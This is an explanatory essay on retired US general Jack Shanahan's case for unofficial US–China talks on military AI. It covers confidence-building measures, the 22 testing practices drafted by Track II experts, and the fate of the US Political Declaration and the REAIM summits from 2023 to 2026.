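# Jack Shanahan on US–China dialogue and confidence-building for military AI

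## Jack Shanahan and his case for talking with China about military AI

John "Jack" Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's first two large artificial intelligence programmes. In 2017 he became the founding director of Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone imagery. He then became the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The Pentagon created JAIC to spread AI across the US armed forces and later merged it into its Chief Digital and AI Office. Shanahan retired in 2020 after 36 years of service in flying, intelligence, policy and command posts. A biographical note, *John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, lists him as an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and a non-resident senior fellow at an institute on America and China at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International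 Studies (SAIS).

Around the time he retired, Shanahan began taking part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts on military AI, and he has argued for such talks ever since. He had spent years trying to get the Pentagon to use more AI, and he still wants it to do so.

### Tracks and confidence-building measures

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments. Track II talks are unofficial talks between experts and former officials, who do not speak for their governments. Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and outside experts, and the officials usually attend in an unofficial capacity.

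Participants in Track II meetings can't commit their governments to anything, which is much of the appeal for Shanahan. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), he described the purpose as open discussion between countries that might not manage it officially. He hoped the unofficial talks would inform "more and more official talks". The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs a long-standing Track II dialogue on AI with Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *From Geneva* (2026), Brookings similarly says that participants could explore new issues before either government had fully worked out its position. It adds that mutual interest, "not mutual trust", has kept the dialogue going.

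Much of the discussion in such talks concerns confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification, a hotline or a shared testing practice that lower the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its forces by treaty. The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which did not require either side to give up any ships, is a good example. During the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Under the 1972 agreement the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their manoeuvres, and give several days' warning of dangerous activities on the high seas. They also promised not to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships.

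The ban on simulated attacks shows how confidence-building measures work. A captain who sees a gun turret swing towards his ship has very little time to decide whether it is harassment or the start of a war. He faces that decision less often if both navies have stopped simulating attacks.

Rules of this kind make a crisis less likely. Other parts of the agreement limited the harm when something did go wrong. The navies exchanged information about collisions through their naval attachés, and their officers met every year to review the incidents, so a collision between two destroyers did not have to become a dispute between heads of government. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 serves only to limit harm, since it is useful mainly once a crisis has begun. Both kinds of measure are possible for military AI. Shared standards of test and evaluation (measuring how a system performs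 and judging whether it is fit for its intended use) could prevent some accidents. An agreed way to investigate an accident could stop the victim from treating it as an attack.

At a CNAS event in March 2021, the political scientist Michael Horowitz suggested something like the 1972 agreement for autonomous systems. He doubted that formal arms control would work for such a general technology, saying "it's not like we had arms control for electricity", according to the transcript, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research said at the same event that the UN was unlikely to agree on binding rules.

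The naval parallel is limited. A captain can read the rules and choose to follow them, but an uncrewed vessel will follow them only if its designers have built them into the software and its testers have checked that they work at sea. Sailors can also see a gun turret on a nearby ship but not an algorithm. These differences are a large part of why testing matters so much in the talks on AI, though it hardly came into the 1972 agreement.

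### The argument of December 2023

Shanahan argued for dialogue with China in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (2023), which he submitted to a US Senate forum on AI and national security on 6 December 2023. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed at a meeting the month before that their governments would hold talks on AI, but those talks had not yet begun. The argument takes up one paragraph near the end of the five-page testimony.

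Shanahan argues that AI is advancing fast, people exaggerate what it can do, and neither the United States nor China has a clear picture of how far the other's military AI has progressed. Yet leaders in both countries are convinced that the other side is rapidly building AI-enabled military systems. He calls the result "a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion and misinterpretation". Each side seeks an advantage and, in its hurry, deploys technology that "may be untested, unproven, and potentially unsafe". Over time, he expects this to create the risk of a rapid escalatory spiral that neither government controls.

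This chain of events can occur even if neither side wants a war and military AI works poorly. A system that its owners have oversold can frighten a rival as much as one that works, and if the rival rushes its own system in response, that system is more likely to malfunction.

Shanahan describes a spiral of competition in deployment but does not spell out how it would turn into a clash. The obvious route is an accident in which an untested system does something its operators did not intend, and the other side is already inclined to assume it was deliberate. Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described another route at the 2021 CNAS event. She argued that militaries that expect an adversary to operate at machine speed feel pressure to match it, with systems that are not yet secure, robust or interpretable. Operating at that speed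 in a crisis leaves people less time to stop an error from spreading.

Shanahan proposes focused talks between states, beginning with the United States and China, at both the unofficial (Track II) and official (Track I) levels. He wants them to include defence representatives with "hands-on experience and expertise with AI". If the trouble starts with exaggeration, people who have tried to field these systems can help because they know how often the systems disappoint. Shanahan told the senators that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), face much the same difficulty as the Pentagon in scaling up AI, which is reassuring if one can believe it.

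A real problem with such talks is whether each side can believe what the other says. Armed forces have good reasons to hide their weaknesses, and sometimes to bluff about their strengths. Discussing how to test a system reveals less than discussing how well it performed, so testing methods are probably the easier place to start. In the same testimony, Shanahan also proposed that US intelligence agencies continuously compare American AI with that of China and Russia. Good assessments would correct American misjudgements, but not Chinese ones.

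### Moving fast and testing properly

The paragraph on talks is the last of twelve recommendations, and most of the other eleven are about speeding up or scaling up. Shanahan asked for substantially more AI funding and "bigger AI bets". He warned that risk aversion leads towards irrelevance and even obsolescence. In his closing paragraphs he dismissed the idea that the United States had lost an AI race to China, but wrote that the United States "cannot afford to slow down". A Chinese officer who read the same five pages would find much that reinforced the suspicion Shanahan was worried about.

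Shanahan saw at least part of the difficulty. His answer was AI assurance, by which he meant test and evaluation, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), together with the principles of responsible AI. He considered testing at least as important for AI as for any other military equipment. On this account the danger lies in skipping the tests, and he saw "no inherent contradiction" between assurance and speed. To achieve both, he would field a basic version early, keep developers, testers and users in constant contact, and try the technology out in experiments, wargames and exercises.

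The two positions are logically consistent. They are somewhat harder to reconcile in detail, because a basic version given to troops is unfinished by design, and Shanahan does not say how much testing it needs before anyone relies on it in combat. The larger problem is that a rival can see how fast the work is moving but not how well the systems are tested. A planner in Beijing who reads about rising American budgets cannot tell a careful programme from a reckless one, and will be tempted to assume the worse. So even a perfectly tested American system adds to the suspicion at the start of Shanahan's chain. If anything, this strengthens the case for talks, since they are one of the few ways to show a rival how the testing is done.

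In June 2026, a little over three months after the United States went to war with Iran, Shanahan joined a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank in New York. According to CFR's transcript, *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, he said that his Chinese counterparts in the Track II talks kept hearing how much AI the United States was using against Iran, and assumed it would go on to use AI everywhere, including in its nuclear forces. He said the Americans told them otherwise, but "the headlines are the headlines".

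At the same event, Shanahan doubted that the Pentagon was doing the testing. American forces had begun to use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, straight from commercial companies. He would have preferred a period of experiment first. He said the companies themselves had recommended that the Pentagon do its own evaluation, but he was "not convinced that is happening" before the models go into combat. He liked about 80 per cent of the Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026, but its idea of "going fast at all costs" troubled him.

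That admission damages his 2023 claim that a well-run defence establishment can be quick and careful at once, though it may not refute it. He later said that the one he knew best was being quick, but that he could not see that it was being careful. He told the CFR audience that other countries conclude they have no choice but to keep up, repeating his 2023 argument, this time in connection with a war. He asked for guardrails or international agreements of some kind, which he expected to be hard to get, but did not say that the United States should slow down.

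### Can competition keep the peace?

Shanahan is uneasy with the phrase "AI arms race". In July 2025 he discussed AI and defence with Kevin Frazier on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, and CNAS's summary, *Scaling Laws* (2025), presents the conversation as a challenge to that "prevalent" narrative. The summary does not give his reasons, but his 2023 testimony suggests some. He calls AI a general-purpose enabling technology and expects the greatest wartime advantage to go to the forces that reorganise themselves to use new technology, which is hard to picture as a race with a finishing line. The chain of suspicion he describes also begins with inflated talk by leaders, and "arms race" is an example of such talk. He doesn't deny that the two countries are competing. He warned the senators of a "race to the bottom" and spoke of "racing dynamics" at the CFR panel.

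Even if it is a race, it might be a stable one. Shanahan takes up this objection in an endnote to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), an article for the magazine *Arms Control Today* that deals mainly with AI's influence on nuclear decisions. The objection comes from the strategist Colin Gray, who wrote about strategic stability in 1980. Shanahan uses the nuclear policy scholar James Acton's definition of that term, under which a deterrence relationship is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its forces out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Gray held that stability can emerge even while weapons change quickly and neither rival can predict what the other will build, provided that a tolerable balance of power survives. In his view, competition itself largely maintains that balance.

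Gray was not writing about AI, but his view is awkward for Shanahan when applied to it. It allows for the rapid change and much of the uncertainty that Shanahan describes, yet leads to the opposite conclusion. If each side's efforts check the other's, neither gains an edge worth fighting for, and the talks matter little.

Shanahan replies that AI is unproven, above all in military use. Nobody is certain how it will perform, and leaders in both countries make inflated claims about it. By contrast, he thinks the rivals in the naval competitions of the late nineteenth century understood their technology well. He therefore concludes that unrestrained competition in AI will not bring stability, "at least not for the immediate future".

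Gray and Shanahan disagree because they have different kinds of uncertainty in mind. Gray allowed for a state that does not know what its rival will build next, while Shanahan is thinking of a state that does not know whether the weapons work, including its own. A balance of power can steady two rivals only if they can roughly judge it, and while one navy can count another's battleships, a targeting algorithm has nothing comparable to count. Shanahan seems to have the better argument on this point. His history is a little generous to the admirals, who spent those decades working out what to do with ironclads and torpedoes and had few big battles to learn from.

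The reply will also hold only for a time, as he acknowledges, because armed forces that use AI in war will learn more about it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the CFR panel that the United States had carried out more than 13,000 AI-assisted strikes in about 38 days of the war with Iran. He did not know the error rate, which was either classified or had not been calculated. Shanahan strongly agreed that the military should find out, and wanted it to compare people, machines and the two working together. Until someone publishes such a comparison, other governments will know a good deal about the scale of American military AI and very little about its reliability, which is a poor basis for the kind of balance Gray described.

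Even a complete answer to Gray would show only that competition won't produce stability by itself, not that talking helps. Shanahan's claims for talking are fairly modest. He told DefenseScoop in 2024 that he "understands completely" why many people are pessimistic about unofficial talks, and that he can be cynical himself. "I just believe that we ought to try," he said. He added that the results remained to be seen, but that he was pleased with the talks' progress after about four years.

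## The unofficial US–China talks since 2019

American and Chinese experts have discussed military AI in at least two series of talks. One is the series Shanahan described to DefenseScoop, and another is the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. The two are easy to confuse because they have covered much of the same ground and used similar exercises, but the public record shows Shanahan taking part only in the first.

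### Two sets of talks

According to DefenseScoop, the group was working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons when Shanahan joined. It later turned to test and evaluation. When the group met in Thailand in May 2024, the Americans hoped to finish a set of testing standards and planned to introduce a new subject, the use of generative AI in chemical and biological warfare. Much of the article's detail comes from a second American participant, a former senior official who spoke anonymously. DefenseScoop interviewed the two separately, and it is unclear from the article whether Shanahan agrees with everything the other participant claimed.

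DefenseScoop does not name the organisers. They were most likely CNAS, where Shanahan is a fellow, and INHR, a group registered in the United States with a branch in Geneva. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) describes a dialogue on the safety of military AI that the two organisations co-host with funding from the charity Founders Pledge. The dialogue's members come from thirteen countries and include retired generals. In May 2024 it convened a working group on AI and biotechnology in Thailand. The place, month and subject match DefenseScoop's account, but INHR does not name Shanahan and neither account mentions the other, so the identification is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

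The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has a clearer public history. At the webinar recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy traced it to a conference in July 2019. Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua centre, and the first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue on the American side, said the worry was an arms race between two governments that communicated very little on the subject. In the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these memos were especially useful because a government that believes its rival is ignorant of the dangers has a reason to cut corners. Shanahan made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023.

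Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the funders as the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. The teams met in neutral countries, and online during the pandemic. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026, the later figure coming from Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

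Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, led the American team for some years. Other members who have spoken or written publicly include the wargame designer Jacquelyn Schneider and Melanie Sisson, who contributed to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint paper by members of both delegations. Shanahan is not named among them. These lists are partial, so he may have attended, but the record does not show that he did. CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026) carried a description of his DefenseScoop podcast interview on 9 March. The description advertises an inside look at the Track II meetings but names no dialogue or host, so it does not settle whether he attended.

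### Definitions and a code of conduct

Shanahan told DefenseScoop that his group took some time to realize that the Chinese defined lethal autonomous weapons differently. He said the two sides were "talking past each other" until they put their definitions in writing. For example, Americans might say "system" where the Chinese used a word that translates as "platform".

He did not explain why that matters, but American usage suggests a reason. In its glossary (Brookings 2024), the American team in the other dialogue defines a weapons system as the weapon plus the equipment, services and people needed to use it. A platform is roughly the vehicle. A rule about autonomous platforms would therefore cover a drone but might not cover software on a server that finds the drone's targets.

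The gap over autonomous weapons is wider. The American glossary uses the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that can select and engage targets once someone has activated it, even if a supervising operator can override it. In a 2018 position paper for UN talks, China listed five characteristics of autonomous weapons: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of circumstances and targets, and it learns in ways that go beyond what people expected.

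If a drone hunts for enemy radars by itself but its operator can call it back, it is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The Chinese definition excludes it because someone can stop it. China could therefore sincerely support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons while building thousands of these drones, and the Americans would think China was cheating.

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams dealt with this by writing parallel glossaries. In Munich in February 2024, they compared the definitions their governments' agencies had published for six terms, without trying to agree on a shared definition for each. The American glossary came out that August, followed by nine more terms in March 2025 and another installment in January 2026. Xiao and colleagues count three terminology reports from each side.

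Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) objects that the two countries still have no agreed glossary. This is true, but a definition vague enough for both governments to sign would only have hidden their disagreement about the recallable drone. Still, the objection has some force. Xiao Qian seems to have hoped for more than two separate lists, since at the 2025 webinar she cited as a precedent the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of work.

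English speakers also confuse their own terms. At the CFR event in June 2026, Shanahan pointed out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit them but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Diplomats elsewhere tend to say "meaningful human control", and he complained that people conflate the two. A commander who studies an area and then launches a weapon to find its own targets there has exercised judgment, but may have little control over what happens next.

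The best candidate for the code of conduct that DefenseScoop mentions is the draft in the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, which came out of two years of consultation among Chinese, American and other experts. The Centre, a mediation organisation in Geneva, wanted participants to move away from their governments' public positions and find common limits before AI weapons became too widespread to restrict. According to its shorter notice, *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, the experts agreed only that considering such limits could make the systems safer and accidental use or escalation less likely. The Centre does not name Shanahan, so the match rests on the subject and the mix of participants.

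### The dead pilot

The unnamed former official told DefenseScoop that the Chinese liked to begin with broad principles, and that the group used made-up incidents to show how little those principles would help in practice. In one tabletop exercise, involving countries with names such as Green-Land and Blue-Land, an algorithm's mistake caused one country's weapon to hit an aircraft and kill the other country's pilot. The weapon's owner had to convince the other side that the attack was unintentional. The players soon decided that this would be impossible between the United States and China.

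A government that had killed the pilot on purpose but wanted to avoid a war would blame the algorithm too, so the victim's government learns almost nothing from that explanation and falls back on what it already thought of its rival. A missile that veers off course has failed in a way engineers recognise, but an algorithm may pick out the wrong aircraft while every part of the weapon is working, and from outside the result looks just like a deliberate shot.

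The official called the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". The Brookings–Tsinghua teams ran a similar exercise. Schneider said at the Brookings webinar that she wrote her accident scenarios so that either country could have been at fault, and that Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The American glossary from that dialogue has an entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". In one version of such a crisis, governments have little confidence that they can tell whether the other side is escalating intentionally.

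Not all of these conversations went well. The unnamed official recalled that, in a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed "a 75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether he could really accept a 25 per cent risk of an accident, he asked whether the result would be one dead American. The unnamed official, who is the only source for the story, said the Chinese official may have been joking.

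Even if he meant the number, it would have been hard to use because it could describe very different risks. If a quarter of all engagements go wrong, a weapon that fires a thousand times makes 250 mistakes. A 25 per cent chance of a single accident during the weapon's service life is a far smaller risk. The two sides cannot tell whether they disagree until they specify what the number measures.

### The 22 testing practices

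CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a white paper that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed in December 2024 after nearly two years of work. The white paper is very probably the set of standards that Shanahan's group had hoped to finish in Thailand, since the subject and timing fit and INHR hosts the full text. CNAS doesn't name the experts, so how much of it Shanahan drafted is unknown.

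*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation) describes the 22 practices in detail. The first, on data, is that testers should work under conditions as close as possible to those of actual use, ideally with real data. Real data is hard to get in military work because testers cannot, for example, photograph an enemy's tanks from every angle, so the experts accept synthetic data as a supplement. They also want a record of where all the data came from.

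The experts also want each system tested before deployment, after it, and again before each move to a different environment, until the system is retired. A model that recognises vehicles in a desert may fail in a snowy forest even if its code hasn't changed. Systems that keep learning in the field are a particular worry because they can change in ways that no one has tested.

The experts also want testers to find out whether people can supervise the machine under operational conditions, presumably when they are tired, hurried and short of information, and not just whether they can overrule it in theory. They want "red teams" to attack the logic of a design before deployment, and planners to identify catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command systems. For generative AI, they ask that errors stay within "negligible limits", to be specified for each test. They give no figure,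 so the dispute over 75 per cent remains unresolved.

The practices on incidents and publication relate to the problem of the dead pilot. Governments should consider agreeing which incidents require an investigation, whether it can cross national borders, who sees classified information, and how much to disclose afterwards. They should also publish parts of their testing process, such as their criteria for how rigorous a test must be and how severe an accident is.

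If Green-Land had done all this before its weapon killed the pilot, it could produce test records showing that the software sometimes mistook one kind of aircraft for another. The records would make its story more plausible but wouldn't prove it, because a commander who wanted to shoot down an aircraft could deliberately choose a weapon with a known fault as cover. Records that appeared only after the shooting would be even less convincing, because Green-Land would have a motive to forge them. Publishing the records in advance may therefore do more for Green-Land's credibility than additional testing.

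With the weapon's logs, investigators might learn more, including whether an operator gave an order and what the sensors recorded. They could also run the software on the same data to see whether it repeats its mistake. They would still not know what the people who sent the weapon there with permission to fire had intended. They would also need permission to investigate, and the unnamed official thought China would probably not admit the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The official also thought neither country would let the other lead the investigation.

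The official wanted a standard each country could apply to itself, under which it finds the cause and keeps the weapon out of the field until it has fixed the fault. Withdrawing the weapon may be the most useful part of the idea, because it is expensive, and a government that had fired on purpose would be reluctant to ground its own fleet to support a lie. But air accident investigations commonly take a year or more, and Blue-Land would have to decide on its response within days.

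The last practice is to use caution, pause and review until states have more experience with military AI. This is in tension with Shanahan's warning to the Senate a year earlier that the United States must not slow down.

By then the group had started work on biology. In December 2025 INHR published twenty recommendations to governments, endorsed by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Tianjin University's biosafety centre, among others. One is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy a dangerous sequence designed by an AI model. Another is for officials to test models for dangerous biological abilities without making anything dangerous in a laboratory to check the models' answers. CNAS experts helped draft the recommendations, but CNAS as an institution does not endorse such documents.

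### Objections to unofficial talks

Both of DefenseScoop's interviewees had heard plenty of criticism. The unnamed official assumed that every meeting included someone assigned to collect information on the Americans, but did not mind, because a report through intelligence channels would reach Beijing faster. That is a good answer for things the Americans want Beijing to hear, but not for what else a listener might learn, such as which failures worry American testers most. Shanahan said that he walks into every meeting with his "eyes wide open", which is reassuring about him but does not remove the risk.

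A second complaint is that the participants have no authority. Ryan Hass of Brookings raised it with his colleague David Edelman in July 2026. Edelman, a former official, replied that governments can deny any connection with the results and pick up only the ideas they like. He added that people in government have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies. This is fair, though governments can also easily ignore ideas they have no connection with.

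The lack of authority is probably more serious on the Chinese side. *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that China's military does not want to talk and that the United States knows very little about how robust Chinese testing is. If so, some of the Chinese experts may not know much about that testing either.

Another criticism is that such talks produce principles but no practice. The unnamed official claimed that this group was particularly good at getting into the "nitty-gritty", and the text of the 22 practices supports this. But they are still recommendations, several of which ask governments only to "consider" something, and their publication does not show that any test officer in either country works differently. Chinese opinion also seems divided. In the Tsinghua report of June 2026, Sun Chenghao advised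 both countries to deepen the principles they already share on military matters "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation", while Xiao Qian favoured joint discussions on safety testing and confidence-building measures for military AI.

The unnamed participant also made the strongest claim for the talks, saying that without Track II, AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the results of the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders. Brookings makes a milder claim about its own dialogue, saying it worked discreetly in part to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

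The unofficial talks could plausibly have influenced officials. The unnamed participant spoke of former officials briefing their old colleagues "over a beer", and the American team met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand. But participants have an obvious interest in claiming influence, and neither account includes confirmation from anyone who was in government at the time. AI would also have been hard to keep off the summit agenda without the talks. ChatGPT had appeared a year before, and two weeks before the summit both governments had signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain. Hass called the official meeting that followed in Geneva in May 2024 "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda, which does not suggest thorough preparation. The unofficial talks probably made it easier for officials to agree to a subject that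 was coming up anyway.

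## The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits, 2023 to 2026

While Shanahan and others talked to Chinese experts in private, the US government tried to get as many countries as possible to endorse a public set of principles, the non-binding *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The State Department launched it on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea had organised. The department revised the Declaration that November. China endorsed the summit's separate closing text but not the Declaration.

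### What states promise

The final Declaration fits on two pages and contains ten measures. It calls on endorsing states to use military AI lawfully, partly by conducting legal reviews, and to keep it within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Senior officials should oversee any system with "high-consequence applications". Each system should have a well-defined use and undergo rigorous testing for that use throughout its life. People who operate a system or approve its use should have enough training to know its limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. States should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

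The Declaration's measures apply to much more than weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that "military AI capabilities" include payroll and promotion software. Both were Pentagon advisers, and Steene had helped develop the Declaration. This breadth explains some odd wording. For example, states promise to minimise only "unintended" bias because an army might deliberately set its promotion software to favour air defence officers or people who speak foreign languages. The breadth also explains why testing must be "appropriate" as well as rigorous. Steene and Jenks want stricter tests where a failure would do more harm.

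The Declaration is not binding and has no system of verification. Steene and Jenks stress that it neither adds to nor alters a state's obligations under international law. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but each decides for itself what is appropriate. Developers should make their methods and data open to audit by their own country's defence personnel, but Steene and Jenks note that the Declaration does not require anyone outside a state's defence establishment to be able to check anything.

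A rival therefore cannot tell whether a state is keeping its promises, so the Declaration does little to ease the mutual suspicion that worries Shanahan. The 22 testing practices from the unofficial talks go a little further by calling for governments to publish some of their criteria.

### Who endorsed it

Michael Depp, then a researcher at CNAS, wrote in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) that no other country publicly endorsed the February draft. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the revised text, and Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, gave the total as 47 later that month. By January 2024 it was 51, including the United States, according to Michael Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, in a news report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *US eyes first multinational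 meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration*.

The State Department held a first full meeting in March 2024. By then 54 states had endorsed the declaration, and they planned three working groups, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The latest official count seems to be "almost 60", which Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, gave that October, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024). Israel and Ukraine were among the newer endorsers.

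China never joined the Political Declaration. Analysts told Amber Wang of the *South China Morning Post* in November 2023 that Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options.

The United States no longer sponsors the Declaration. Its meetings and working groups stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported, arguing that the measure could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and accepts "any lawful use".

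At the CFR event in June 2026, Shanahan complained that that part of the strategy conflated responsible AI with diversity programmes, "two things that have nothing to do with each other". He also said he was very proud of the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, before he retired. The Declaration derives partly from those principles, and Steene and Jenks trace its measure on bias directly to them. Shanahan did not mention the Declaration at the event, however, and his pride in the principles does not show that he endorses it.

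### The missing nuclear clause

Shanahan's only easily found comment on the Declaration is in the first endnote of his September 2025 article for *Arms Control Today*, where he points out that the February 2023 draft's clause on nuclear weapons is missing from the final text. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the draft's twelve points, so readers can compare the two versions.

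| Subject | Draft, February 2023 | Final text, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of, and stay involved in, all actions critical to a decision to use them | No mention |
| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care", with no mention of judgment in this measure |
| Switching a system off | A required ability | One example of a suitable safeguard |
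| Exports of military AI | A subject for further talks | No mention |
| Methods and data | Auditable | Auditable by, and transparent to, the state's own defence personnel |
| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce it |

Depp was generous in considering every change apart from the nuclear one either an improvement or "exceedingly minor". The additions on transparency and automation bias are improvements, but making the off switch only an example and dropping human judgment from the measure on care both loosen the declaration. The deleted phrase on human judgment is the one Shanahan quoted at CFR from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Depp also thought states had dropped their pledge to keep talking, but it is still among the commitments at the end.

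The biggest loss was the nuclear clause, which asked states to "maintain human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* had treated it as a central proposal of the draft.

The only documented reason for the clause's removal comes from Depp, who writes that many of the signatories did not want "to legitimize, in their view, nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them". A government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons might well feel that a rule about how to decide on their use accepts that someone may use them. But Depp does not name a country or an official, and Steene and Jenks do not mention the clause in their paragraph-by-paragraph review of the final text.

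The practical effect of the removal is debatable. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise in a 2022 UN working paper, so the clause would have committed them to nothing new. India, Pakistan, Israel and China had not endorsed the Declaration when Depp wrote in March 2024.

Many governments now agree that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons, but Shanahan takes the missing clause as evidence that this is "an agreement in principle rather than in practice". He also cites the 2022 working paper, which covers nuclear weapons but not AI, while the Declaration covers AI but not nuclear weapons. He presumably means that governments accept the idea when asked but have not made it a shared commitment. He does not assess the Declaration's other measures.

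### From The Hague to A Coruña

Shanahan's note leaves out the REAIM summits, the first of which complicates his account. That summit, in The Hague, ended with a Call to Action that 57 governments endorsed. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in a law journal, the endorsers included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. China and the United States could therefore agree to the same text on military AI, though it was easy to accept, since governments promised to continue the discussion and invited each other to develop national strategies.

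The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced REAIM's twenty-paragraph *Blueprint for Action* (2024). Its endorsers accept that humans remain responsible for what military AI does and cannot transfer this responsibility to a machine. They commit to further talks on rigorous testing and encourage confidence-building measures and exchanges of good practice.

Paragraph 5 of the Blueprint restores the nuclear clause almost word for word, adding that it is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This addition addresses the objection Depp reported, which makes his explanation more believable. A large group of states had therefore put AI and human control of nuclear weapons into one document a year before Shanahan's article. Shanahan's conclusion still holds, because the Blueprint isn't binding and China didn't join it, but the consensus had got somewhat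 further than his two examples suggest.

Sixty-one countries endorsed the Blueprint, while 30 others that had sent government representatives did not, according to johansen.se's *Global powers are grappling with 'responsible' use of military AI*. China was one of the 30, mainly because of the nuclear language, according to Just Security. This is puzzling, since two months later Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Part of the explanation may be that the Seoul wording is broader. A rule about "informing" a decision could cover warning sensors and intelligence analysis, where a government may want to use AI extensively. China may also have preferred to deal with Washington directly, though neither explanation is documented.

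The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters that only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its text, Pathways to Action, and that the United States and China both declined. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reported 40 endorsing states three weeks later. An undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45, including Britain, France and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons.

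Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Those policies were still fairly mild; for example, endorsing states would share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security". The Seoul text had also been more detailed than its predecessor and had gained support, so detail alone probably doesn't explain the later fall. The loss of American backing is the more obvious difference.

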